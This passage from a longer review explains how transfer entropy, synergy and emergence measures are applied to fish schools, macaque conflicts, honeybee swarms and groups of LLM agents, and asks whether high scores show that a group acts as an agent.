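When a few fish turn together, the turn can spread through the whole school in a wave. Biologists have long conjectured that such waves are *information cascades*, in which each animal passes information to the next. Transfer entropy, used earlier to test whether a group variable depends on its components, can also measure information passing between two animals. It is how much adding the source animal's past improves a prediction of the target animal's next move, over a prediction from the target's past alone.

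Transfer entropy is an average and is never negative, but each moment also has its own *local* value, which can be:

t(Y→X) = log₂ [ P(X now | past of X and of Y) / P(X now | past of X) ]

Suppose a fish's own past gives it a 10% chance of turning in the next moment. If its neighbour has already turned, which happens one time in seven, the chance is 40%. Otherwise it is 5%. When the fish turns after its neighbour, the local transfer entropy is log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. When it turns before its neighbour, the value is log₂(0.05/0.1) = −1 bit, because the turn was less likely given what the neighbour had done. The average over all moments, including those when the fish swims straight on, is only 0.085 bits.

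In *Quantifying and Tracing Information Cascades in Swarms*, Wang, Miller and colleagues (2012) applied the local measure to simulated animals that avoid close neighbours, align with those at a middle distance and move towards those further away. They also computed *active information storage*, the information that an animal's own past gives about its next move. In a swarm that started as a square, the animals at the edges adjusted first. The changes spread inward, and then a new wave spread outward from the centre. Storage peaked before transfer, both in this swarm and when three separate swarms merged into one.

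In *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017) looked for the same effect in real animals. They filmed groups of five rummy-nose tetras in a ring-shaped tank, where a fish can only swim on or turn back. Ten one-hour trials produced 455 collective U-turns. The source variable was the difference between the headings of two fish, and the target was the second fish's change of direction. Transfer entropy was highest at a delay of 0.12 seconds, a plausible reaction time.

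Local values peaked during the U-turns. When a fish turned, its incoming values were positive from fish that had already turned and negative from fish that had not. The first fish to turn therefore had the most negative incoming values, and the last had the most positive.

The order in which the fish turn is visible on the film, so the result is a good check that the measure picks up a real cascade. It is weaker evidence of anything new, because the same signs would appear whenever one fish's turn makes another's more likely. The significance test also resampled the source values as if frames 0.02 seconds apart were independent, which probably makes small values look more significant than they are. The peaks are more convincing because they recur across hundreds of turns.

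In both studies, transfer was low when the animals moved steadily together. When a school swims in perfect formation, each fish's next move is already predictable, so the other fish's movements add little information. For the same reason, transfer could be close to zero in a team of AI agents that has agreed on a plan and is steadily carrying it out.

Transfer entropy also can't establish that one animal influences another. *Decoding collective communications using information theory tools* recommends it for distinguishing influence from correlation, such as the correlation between two birds that follow the same leader. But suppose the leader picks left or right at random each second, one bird copies it a second later, and the other copies it two seconds later. The transfer entropy from the quicker bird to the slower one is 1 bit, although neither affects the other. Conditioning on the leader's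 past removes the error, but only if the analyst has recorded the leader. Crosato and colleagues describe their values as measures of what an observer can predict, and say that only an intervention can measure a causal effect.

### Whether the fish or the network changes

Frightened schools of fish pass alarms on more readily. Sosna, Twomey and colleagues (2019), in *Individual and collective encoding of risk in animal groups*, asked whether this happens because each fish becomes more responsive or because the fish change their positions, which alters the network of who sees whom.

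Researchers filmed groups of 40 golden shiners before and after releasing Schreckstoff, a substance from damaged fish skin that signals danger. On first exposure, the distance to the nearest neighbour fell by about 2 cm. Each fish saw 4.5 fewer neighbours on average, but neighbours filled more of its view. Startles became more frequent, and the average cascade of startles involved about one more fish. By the third exposure, the fish had partly got used to the substance. They still startled more often, but they didn't move closer together and the cascades didn't grow. The third exposure is therefore a useful natural control for separating how often startles begin from how far they spread.

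To separate the two explanations, Sosna and colleagues took these steps:

1. They estimated how likely a fish was to be the first to respond to another's startle. The best predictors were its distance from the startled fish and how much of its view that fish filled. Adding whether the startle came before or after the Schreckstoff didn't significantly improve the prediction (p = 0.27).
2. They used these probabilities to build a network from the fishes' actual positions. In a simulation on that network, each fish added up its neighbours' recent startles and startled once the total passed a threshold.
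3. They changed responsiveness and positions separately in the model. Changing responsiveness alone did not produce the larger cascades, while changing positions did.

They conclude that the school encodes risk mainly in its spatial structure. The non-significant result in the first step can't rule out a small change in responsiveness, so this conclusion depends mostly on the simulation. Nobody tested it in real fish by moving them closer together without frightening them. The result may also not hold for other species. *Collective order and group structure of shoaling fish* cites evidence that alarm cues did affect the interaction rules of X-ray tetras.

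Still, a group can become more sensitive even if its members respond to one another exactly as before. An analyst who saw only that the group's score rose after the alarm might wrongly conclude that the fish had become more cooperative.

### Collective computation in a macaque society

Flocks and schools form patterns, but these may not be useful to anyone. The biologist Jessica Flack and colleagues study *collective computation*, in which members separately gather noisy information and the group combines it into a result that members can use. In *Capturing collective conflict dynamics with sparse social circuits* (2014), Lee, Daniels and colleagues count a group property as the output of a computation if it has consequences for the group or its members, arises from coordinated interactions, and settles to a stable value in a biologically relevant time.

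Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, gives the example of power among pigtailed macaques. Each monkey learns from its fights which others it is likely to lose to, and signals subordination to them in peaceful moments. The network of signals shows how much the group agrees that a given monkey can win fights. This consensus changes more slowly than the fights do and predicts how harmful an encounter is likely to be.

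For Flack, downward causation begins when members adjust their behaviour to their own estimates of such a group property. In her stronger version, the property must also predict the group's future and survive small disturbances, and nearly all members must use it and largely agree about it. This version is more demanding than a positive Δ score, which concerns only prediction. *An Investigation into the Causal Mechanism of Political Opinion Dynamics* (2025) applied it to a simulation of political opinion. That shows the conditions can be measured, but not that real electorates meet them.

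In *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures*, Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2018) modelled how animals' dominance decisions produce a power structure, and scored that structure by its mutual information with the animals' true fighting abilities. In their model, conflicts of interest between the animals could make the power structure more accurate, which benefited all of them.

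In *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system*, Daniels, Krakauer and Flack (2017) analysed four months of records of which monkeys took part in each fight in a captive group of 48 macaques. A model in which every monkey joined fights independently failed to reproduce the distribution of fight sizes. Two other models did reproduce it, one that matched how often each pair took part in the same fight and one in which each monkey that joined could draw in others.

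In both successful models, the group was close to a *critical point*, where a small change in a few members spreads through the whole group. In simulations, the group's sensitivity peaked when three to five monkeys fought continuously, and came close to that peak when only the two or three most influential monkeys did. These are predictions from fitted models, and nobody has tested them by forcing the real monkeys to fight.

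Some powerful macaques act as police by breaking up other monkeys' fights. Quanta Magazine's *How Nature Solves Problems Through Computation* (2017) reports that when Flack removed some of them, the group became fractured and chaotic. This intervention supports the importance of policing but not the prediction about forced fights, because the most influential monkeys in Daniels and colleagues' models tended to be weak ones. *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* (Flack, Krakauer and de Waal, 2005) compares such removals to knocking out a gene, and points out that a removal with no visible effect may only mean that something else has taken over the same role.

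The macaque data also show how little a group-level match says about the members. Lee and colleagues looked for rules that link one fight to the next, using the score

ΔP = (times j fights after i − average number in shuffled data) / (fights involving i)

where i can be a pair of monkeys. If a pair took part in 40 fights, a third monkey fought next after 12 of them, and shuffling the order of the fights would give 6, then ΔP is 0.15. Rules of this kind, in which two monkeys affect a third, captured some important features of the data, but many different settings produced the same distribution of fight sizes. DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack (2010), in *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict*, had found that such three-way rules don't reduce to rules about pairs. Daniels and colleagues' pairwise models don't contradict this, because they describe who joins the same fight, not who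 joins the next one.

### How honeybee swarms avoid deadlock

A honeybee swarm that has left its hive must choose one new home. Several hundred scouts inspect possible sites and advertise them with waggle dances. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) studied the *stop signal*, a short vibration that a bee usually delivers by butting a dancer with her head. One signal rarely ends a dance, but several together make the dancer more likely to quit.

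The researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest sites and let each choose between two identical boxes. They marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow, then recorded which scouts sent stop signals to which.

| Phase | Signals from scouts for the other box | Signals from scouts for the same box |
|---|---|---|
| While the swarm was choosing | 213 | 24 |
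| After it had chosen | 185 | 210 |

Assuming both camps sent equally many signals and behaved alike, a sender's colour provided 0.53 bits of information about the dancer's colour during the choice, and almost none afterwards. Since a few very active bees could have produced this pattern, the researchers also counted distinct senders. At least 46 bees signalled to the other camp and at least 14 to their own, and the difference remained significant.

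Two further swarms had only one box to consider. If stop signals mainly suppress dancing for a rival site, they should be rarer in this case, and they were. Before the decision, 26% of dancers received one, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. After the decision, the figures were 86% with one box and 77% with two, which fits the idea that the signals then serve to end all dancing before the swarm flies.

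A mathematical model suggests why it matters which dancers receive stop signals. In the model, if scouts signal every dancer they meet, a swarm with two equally good sites gets stuck with half its scouts supporting each. If they signal dancers for the other site often enough, any small lead grows and the swarm settles on one site at random. When one site is better by enough, the model predicts that the swarm will choose it. Blocking the signals in a live swarm would test this explanation directly.

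Of the animal studies here, this one comes closest to showing a group that chooses as a unit. It used no measure of synergy or emergence, relying instead on knowing which bee had visited which box. It also shows why agreement is a poor test of unity, since the swarm's members were trying to silence one another while the swarm was making its choice. An individual may not need much information to play its part. In a study of foraging, *Hive Minded* reports that the stop signals probably came from bees that didn't know the quality of the food had changed.

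### What carries over to AI agents

The problem of the unrecorded leader is worse for AI agents than for birds. Two copies of a model may react in the same way to the same error message, one a few seconds after the other, and the log will then show apparent transfer from the faster copy to the slower. An experimenter can check for this by changing only the faster copy's context, but a similar test is much harder with fish.

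The question about the shiners is also easier to answer for AI agents. Suppose a coding team starts spreading false alarms after a security warning. An experimenter can restore the agents' earlier contexts but keep the new pattern of who reads whose messages, then restore the earlier pattern but keep the new contexts. Sosna and colleagues could make this comparison only in a simulation, but here the experimenter can make it with the agents themselves. An experimenter could also copy a team that is split between two equally good plans and run it 100 times with the agents' objections to each other's plans and 100 times without them. If the objections work like stop signals, more of the runs without them should stay split.

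Some advantages of animal studies don't carry over to AI teams. Crosato and colleagues had about 1.85 million positions for each fish, and they pooled all pairs by assuming that the fish behaved alike. An AI team's log may contain only 50 rounds, and its agents may have different roles. Animals also have bodies, so their positions limit who can see whom and suggest a group variable, such as the centre of a school. An AI agent can read a message from any other agent, even one written days ago, so an analyst can't infer the communication network from distance.

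Biologists also have an independent reason to expect a swarm's choice to serve the swarm, because its bees depend on a shared home and natural selection has favored colonies that chose well. A new team of separately trained AI agents has no such history, and shared weights or a shared prompt don't replace it. The macaques are a better comparison for agents that serve different users, because macaques have conflicting interests and still produce a group-level result that individuals can use.

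## What has been measured in groups of AI agents

An experimenter can control exactly what an AI agent sees, which is impossible with a macaque. Riedl used this control in the number-guessing experiment, applying several tests of synergy to the same groups of agents. The experiment was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In the main experiment, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The only feedback is "too high" or "too low", and the agents learn nothing else about one another, not even how many there are.

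Identical guesses rarely solve this game. Suppose ten agents need their guesses to add up to 87. If they all guess 8, the total is 80, and if they all guess 9, it is 90. If they always change their guesses together, the total alternates between 80 and 90 forever, but they succeed if seven agents settle on 9 and three on 8. Human groups solve the game reliably by taking on different roles in this way.

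Riedl first ran 7,150 groups of three to 15 agents. Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about half. The main experiment used a temperature of 1 and 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the agents received the rules and advice to search by halving the remaining range.
- **Persona:** each agent also received an invented character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer.
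- **Theory of mind:** each agent received a character and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

Some agents in the third condition clearly followed the instruction. One wrote, "If my compañeros are clever, they'll flank me with 8 and 10." Even so, success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

### Results for pairs and for the group's error

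The first two tests were pair synergy and Ψ, with the group's error as the group variable. A third test measured how well three agents' current guesses together predict the group's next error, and whether they predict it better than the best pair among them.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Ψ above its null model | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
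| Triplets predict the next error | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Triplets predict it better than the best pair | p = 0.026 | About zero gain | About zero gain |

The pair result is the strongest evidence of synergy, because only 5% of groups should be significant by chance. With MMI as the redundancy measure, the overall share of significant groups fell from 32% to 20%, still well above the 5% expected by chance.

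The pooled p-value for Ψ was below 10⁻¹⁶, although only about 3.5% of single groups were significant, which is fewer than chance alone should produce. The two results are compatible because Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p over all groups. If there is no effect, each group contributes 2 on average, so 600 groups should total about 1,200. If every group had a p-value of 0.25, none would be significant, but the total would be 1,664 and the pooled p-value about 10⁻¹⁷.

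Pooling can therefore show that the 600 groups, taken together, scored higher against their null models than expected by chance. It can't show which groups had the effect, how many did or how large it was. It also can't rule out the persistence problem that affects block shuffling. After Riedl removed each agent's time trend, the median group scored only 0.073 bits above its null model, and more than a quarter of groups scored below theirs.

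A group can also score above the null while its own Ψ is negative, because the null can be far below zero. In that case, the theory doesn't guarantee any synergy. With two bins, the group's error has at most 1 bit of entropy, so Ψ can't exceed about 1 bit. The highest corrected score was 4.881, so the shuffled data for that group must have had a median Ψ of about −3.9 or lower.

The pair test depends heavily on what the analyst subtracts. When Riedl repeated it with three bins instead of two, the conditions that passed changed with the baseline:

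| Behaviour removed first | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's linear time trend | p = 0.0004 | p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.991 |
| What a simulated binary search would do | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |

Riedl considers the second baseline stricter because it removes what agents would do by following the feedback without coordinating. Riedl attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. On that view, only the theory-of-mind groups have synergy that their members' separate searching can't explain. If so, the strong results for the other two conditions probably reflect separate searching. The remaining p-value, 0.025, wouldn't be significant after correction for the six tests in the table, which would require a p-value below 0.0083.

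The game's design also limits what any of these scores could mean. Each guess is a separate request to the model, and the prompt contains only the agent's character, its own past guesses and the feedback. Anyone who knew how a single agent responds to every possible history could therefore simulate the whole group exactly. The agents affect one another only through one shared bit per round.

### Coordination, roles and success

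Triplets predicted the next error only in the theory-of-mind groups, and Riedl interprets this as a sign that the prompt turned a collection of individuals into a collective. The comparison with pairs suggests that these groups more closely resembled agents copying one another than agents preserving only their joint parity. If three agents copied one another, one would predict as much as all three, so the triplet would add nothing to what a pair predicts. If they preserved only their joint parity, each pair would predict nothing and the triplet would predict 0.531 bits.

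Riedl accepts this and describes their coordination as robust but "informationally redundant", because all the agents adjust to the same feedback. Riedl and Rosas also report synergy in pairs but not in triplets. The groups that coordinated best therefore had the smallest share of significant pair synergy and no sign of synergy among three agents. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that prompts can turn aggregates into "higher-order collectives".

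The evidence for separate roles is better. Riedl compared statistical models that allowed for lasting differences between agents, such as a tendency to guess high, with models that did not. More groups had such differences in the persona condition than in the plain one, and more still in the theory-of-mind condition. The choice of characters had no detectable effect on a group's success, so having a character seems to matter more than which one it is.

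Successful groups had shorter records, so Riedl used only the first ten rounds to test whether synergy and redundancy were linked to success. About 23% of groups had already finished by then, and the analysis gave more weight to groups similar to them to compensate. Neither quantity predicted success alone, but their combination did (p = 0.014), and each strengthened the other's association with success by 27% on the log-odds scale. This fits the example with the target of 87, where the agents need both a common aim and different guesses. However, this is one result from one task, and ten rounds give only nine transitions to fill a table of 16 cells for each pair.

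A further analysis tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing early synergy. The estimated indirect effect was 0.034 (p = 0.053), which is described as marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. "Marginal" is the better description, since the prompt didn't significantly change success overall.

### The four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per condition:

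| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, plain | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Success, persona | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Success, theory of mind | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |
| Pair synergy, pooled p | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Ψ, pooled p | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.662 | 0.0002 |

The three stronger models did better with personas than without, but adding the theory-of-mind instruction helped only Llama 70B, and only slightly. The pooled pair test can't be a good measure of successful coordination, because it was significant even for Llama 8B, whose groups mostly swung between too high and too low until time ran out.

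Qwen3 had the strongest pair results, but its prompt differed from the other models' prompts. Its agents got stuck in endless reasoning when the feedback seemed contradictory, for example when 8 was too low and 9 too high, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it. That instruction makes an agent more persistent, and persistence alone can produce apparent synergy under both redundancy measures in the study. Running another model with the same instruction would show how much the instruction contributed to Qwen3's results.

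### Measuring influence between agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have often measured coordination by how much one agent's action changes another's. In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues gave agents extra reward for having such influence. Their method compares the second agent's likely response b to what the first agent did, a, with its average response to everything the first agent might have done:

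Influence = Σ P(b | a) log₂ [P(b | a) / P(b)], with P(b) = Σ P(a′) P(b | a′)

The first sum is over the second agent's possible responses, and the second sum is over the first agent's possible actions, all in the same situation. Suppose the second agent follows the first left or right 90% of the time. If the first agent chooses by a fair coin flip, its influence is 0.531 bits. If it goes left 99% of the time, its average influence falls to 0.025 bits, although the second agent still follows it 90% of the time. A team with a predictable leader can therefore score close to zero.

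Agents trained with this extra reward collected more in total in two simulated dilemmas over shared resources. Ryan Lowe and colleagues warned in the same year that messages may carry information about the sender without affecting the receiver. An experimenter should therefore change a message and check whether the receiver acts differently. Even then, influence is weak evidence of unity, because chess opponents also influence each other.

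*The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (2026) studies teams built from pretrained models. Classifiers and model readouts each observe a different view of an object and send a few bits to a receiver, which identifies the object's class. In a solvable version of the problem, partners with identical individual statistics can be either useless or error-free together, so testing each member alone can miss the value of a partnership, as in the XOR case. This benefit doesn't require the partners to share a goal, because the receiver makes the final decision.

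*CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for causes in simulations of language-model agents. It turns hypotheses about the agents' behaviour into measurable factors. It then looks for a small set of factors that makes the others unnecessary for predicting a chosen group outcome, and for the chain of causes behind that outcome. This could help an experimenter decide where to intervene, but it doesn't show that the group is an agent, since such a search could also find the causes of a traffic jam.

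### Cascades predicted from single agents

Researchers can measure influence on language models directly by rewriting the prompt. Baumann and Starnini did this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), using networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent saw a political post and was told how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post. The agent then decided whether to share it too.

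This response was measured by asking a single agent whether it would share a post when m of its k contacts had shared it, 200 times for each combination of m and k. The answer depended on more than the fraction m/k. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

An agent gets a new chance to share whenever more of its contacts do. If f(m, k) is the probability that it shares when asked once, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

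F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, an agent whose probabilities of sharing a post are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 at its first three exposures has a 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.72 probability of sharing it by the third. Baumann and Starnini put these cumulative probabilities into an existing theory of how cascades spread and predicted the full simulations well, including sudden jumps. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights reached about 73% of the agents once 1.6% had shared it at the start. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts could be badly wrong.

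They point out that the agreement was to be expected, because the agents had no memory and responded only to the post and the two numbers. But it does show that a whole population can change suddenly without a group-level goal. It also suggests a demanding baseline for other studies: an analyst could measure how single agents respond in context, simulate a group from those responses, and look for behaviour in the real group that the simulation fails to reproduce.

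### Group size and shared conventions

Populations of agents can also settle on a choice that their members didn't initially favour. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt contains no instruction to reach agreement across the population, and each agent remembers only its last five meetings.

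That leaves 1,365 possible memories. For each one, Flint and colleagues extracted the model's probability of choosing each word, so they could simulate large populations without running the model at every step. They did this for four models and eleven word pairs, and compared an agent's first choice with the word that groups of 24 agreed on.

Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes created one where there had been none, and sometimes reversed it. When the options were "her" and "his", all four models started with nearly the same preference, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents agreed on "her" while those of GPT-4o and Llama agreed on "his". When the options were "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

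Larger groups were also more predictable. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the probability of agreeing on "African" rose with the size of the group:

| Agents | Probability of agreeing on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

An equation for very large populations explains why. Let x_k be the fraction of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j. Then

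dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

In most cases, the equation has two resting points, with everyone using one word or everyone using the other. Sometimes only one is stable. When both are, a population that starts with empty memories still moves towards the same one every time. Small groups can end up at the other by chance, but large groups almost never do.

The equation predicts from individual responses and random meetings alone that a large population will always reach the same word, so this outcome doesn't show that the population has that word as its goal. Measures of synergy wouldn't detect the agreement, because once everyone always uses one word, the group's choice has no entropy and Ψ is zero. The experiment does show that a safety test on one agent, or on a group of a different size, can give the wrong answer about a population. It used identical models that could all meet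 one another. Flint and colleagues caution that "misalignment" here means a departure from the agents' own initial preferences, not from human values.

### Separate groups with similar ideas

A third kind of study measures how varied a group's output is. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss and write research proposals on 20 topics. They ran 50 separate discussions per topic in each setting and scored the proposals with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. It is calculated from the eigenvalues λ of a table of similarities between proposals, scaled to add up to 1:

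Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Four identical proposals score 1 and four completely different ones score 4. If three are identical and the fourth is completely different, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of 1.75. In paired comparisons, the score matched expert judgments of diversity 87% of the time.

Groups of agents playing junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08 for variety of ideas, while teams playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals were rated slightly better, 8.50 against 7.88 out of 10, but the rater was a language model. Authority alone doesn't explain the difference in variety, because senior characters produced more varied ideas than junior ones when they talked as equals. Ideas were also more varied at the start when agents wrote down their own before reading anyone else's.

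Adding agents helped very little. Chen and colleagues report that the score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

The study attributes the loss of variety to the way interaction links the agents. However, the score compares proposals from separate discussions, whose participants did not interact with each other. A low score means that different groups produced similar ideas, possibly because they used the same model, prompt and structure. Within a single discussion, the ideas became more varied over the rounds. The study is therefore useful evidence about how to organize agents for creative work, but weak evidence about whether any one group acted as a unit.

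### How far these groups are from working teams

The groups in these studies are very different from the teams that now do long technical projects:

| Group | Agents | What each agent contributes | What it learns about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedl | 10 | A number from 0 to 50 | Whether the total is too high or too low |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 to 7 | Ideas and criticism | The discussion so far |
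| Flint and colleagues | Up to about 10,000, simulated | One of two words | Its partners' words in its last five meetings |
| Baumann and Starnini | 1,000 | A decision to share a post or not | How many of its contacts have shared |
| Fermat team (Martin) | 1,000 | Parts of a formal proof | The contents of a shared database |

The large populations in the table made very simple choices, and the agents that held real discussions worked in small groups. The experiments also used older models, such as GPT-4.1 from April 2025, while the Fermat team ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The earlier Fermat project, which took eleven days, had a richer division of labour than any of the experiments. Anthropic says the agents wrote mathematical statements, checked one another's statements and proved them, while people only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

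Applying the same tests to such a team would require far more data. Ψ subtracts one term for each agent, and a short log makes every term slightly too high. With 1,000 agents, a binary group variable, two bins per agent and 50 rounds, this bias alone would push Ψ about 14 bits below zero, although the group variable can carry at most 1 bit. Reducing the bias to 0.1 bits would take more than 7,000 rounds. Tabulating single-agent responses would also become impractical if agents chose among 1,000 messages instead of two words, because five remembered meetings would allow about 10³⁰ full memories.

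Working teams also face problems that the simple games leave out. According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but they struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Paliskara and colleagues studied simulated group food orders and found that blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did.

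Paliskara and colleagues have released three of their four environments, in which each agent has its own user and the agents share a resource. A practical next experiment would be to run the same team in these environments with and without access to its messages, then fit one-agent and many-agent models to both sets of runs. This would test whether communication makes a common goal a better predictor of the agents' choices than their users' separate goals.

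## Whether a high score shows that the group is an agent

A test for agency is useful only if agents pass it and other things fail it. Measures of synergy and emergence give high scores to some systems that plainly have no goals, and scores of zero or less to some groups that act as a unit.

### Synergy without agency

A logic gate is the simplest example of a high score without agency. If the inputs to an XOR gate are two coin flips, they have one bit of synergy about its output, but the gate has no goals.

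The Ising model of a magnet is a less artificial case. Spins on a grid point up or down, and each tends to match its neighbours. A hot grid is disordered, but below a critical temperature most spins point the same way. In *Synergy as a warning sign of transitions*, Marinazzo, Angelini and colleagues (2019) simulated a grid of 512 by 512 spins and measured how much information two neighbours on opposite sides of a spin give about it. Redundancy was highest at the critical temperature. Synergy peaked while the grid was still disordered, under both MMI and BROJA. They suggest that such a peak might help to anticipate sudden changes like financial crises. But each spin follows the same rule at every temperature, so the peak shows only that a transition is near, not that the spins have goals.

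Simple oscillators can also score highly on emergence. In *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) simulated eight communities of 32 oscillators, which adjust their rhythms to one another. They recorded which communities were internally in step at each moment and computed the revised Φ, which adds back redundancy. Φ was zero when the oscillators were out of step, peaked sharply when communities kept falling in and out of step, and shrank when they stayed in step. A team of AI agents that keeps drifting in and out of agreement could score highly for the same reason, even if it gets nothing done.

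### What synergy shows about how members interact

Synergy doesn't prove even that there is a group interaction, in which three or more members affect one another jointly. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two things that people often confuse. A high-order *mechanism* is a rule that involves three or more parts at once and can't be broken down into rules for pairs. High-order *behaviour* is a statistical pattern in the whole that the pairs don't account for.

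Their example has three spins, each of which tends to differ from the other two. Since a spin has only two positions, at least two of them must match. The same happens if three coding agents each try to avoid the others' files but have only two files to work on. Suppose they never all choose the same file, and the other six arrangements are equally likely. The mutual information between any two agents' choices is then 0.082 bits, which adds up to 0.245 bits over the three pairs. The joint entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits instead of 3, so the total dependence is 0.415 bits. That is 0.170 bits more than the pairs account for, although no rule involves more than two agents.

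Caprioglio, Mediano and Berthouze (2025), in *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems*, worked out when pairwise links have this effect. For three units with symmetric linear links of strengths x, y and z, synergy outweighs redundancy exactly when

−2xyz > (xy)² + (xz)² + (yz)² − (xyz)²

The right-hand side is always positive in a stable system with links between all three units, so synergy can dominate only if the product xyz is negative. This happens if all three units push one another apart, or if two of them follow a third but avoid each other. With all links at −0.3, the left side is 0.054 and the right side is 0.024, so synergy dominates, whereas redundancy dominates with all links at +0.3. A negative product isn't always enough. If two units follow a third with strength 0.5 and avoid each other with strength only −0.05, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.064, so redundancy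 still dominates.

For larger systems, Caprioglio and colleagues proved that at least one such triangle is necessary, but their proof covers only weak interactions. Simulations of up to nine units with stronger interactions gave the same result. A team may therefore score high on synergy simply because its agents avoid duplicating one another's work.

Real group interactions can produce synergy too. In *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems*, Robiglio, Neri and colleagues (2024) simulated a magnet and a spreading habit among 200 members. In the habit model, a member can pick up the habit from one contact, and has an extra chance if both other members of a trio have it. Trios with a three-way interaction had more synergy than trios with only pairwise links. Adding up the transfer entropies between pairs hardly distinguished the two kinds of trio.

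In the magnet, the difference appeared only when the three-way coupling exceeded about 0.5 and the pairwise coupling stayed below 1. Above a pairwise coupling of 1, the spins line up and stop carrying information. In the other model, the difference appeared only when the rescaled rate of group spreading, λ₂, exceeded 1. If the pairwise rate was below 1, the pairwise rate also had to exceed 2√λ₂ − λ₂ (0.75 when λ₂ is 2.25), or the habit died out. Even randomly chosen trios showed some synergy, so detecting the mechanism required comparing trios.

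*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, a review by Pérez-Reche (2026), adds two sources of apparent group interaction. Members may respond to a shared environment that the data omit, such as a database that a team's log doesn't record. Or the time step may be so long that a series of exchanges between pairs looks like one group event. Pérez-Reche concludes that researchers can't identify the mechanism from observation without further assumptions, sufficiently detailed dynamics or interventions.

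### Unity without synergy

Ten copies of a model that carry out one plan in lockstep are a reasonable candidate for a single agent, yet their Ψ is strongly negative. If their actions never vary, every information score, including Ψ, is zero.

The same problem arises when one member runs the team. Suppose a coordinator posts a bit each round, repeating its previous bit with probability 0.9, and a helper posts whatever the coordinator posted one round earlier. Once the coordinator's current post is known, the helper's current post gives no further information about the pair's next posts, so synergy is zero under any definition that divides information into non-negative parts. Outsiders may still predict the pair very well by assuming that it pursues the coordinator's goal.

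Good coordination can lower a synergy score. The conferring agents succeed if exactly one of them goes to the site, so success is the XOR of their choices. They succeed 90% of the time, and their choices have 0.469 bits of synergy about success. Two agents that each decide by a separate coin flip score 1 bit, while a pair that always succeeds scores zero. This is a difficulty for Riedl and Rosas's criterion, which requires synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes.

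### The pairs side by side

The table compares the toy pairs with the two mice in separate boxes and with the conferring pair. Its values are in bits and hold if the mice and the conferring agents start afresh each round. The last two columns allow any goal, including one about the pair's own posts.

| Pair | Dependence in the same round | Synergy about the next round (BROJA) | Ψ of the sum | Best group goal, compared with chance | Best group goal, compared with separate goals |
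|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Copying | 1 | 0 | −0.531 | 1.531 | 0.469 |
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 1.062 | 0 |
| Two mice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.556 | 0 |
| Conferring | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

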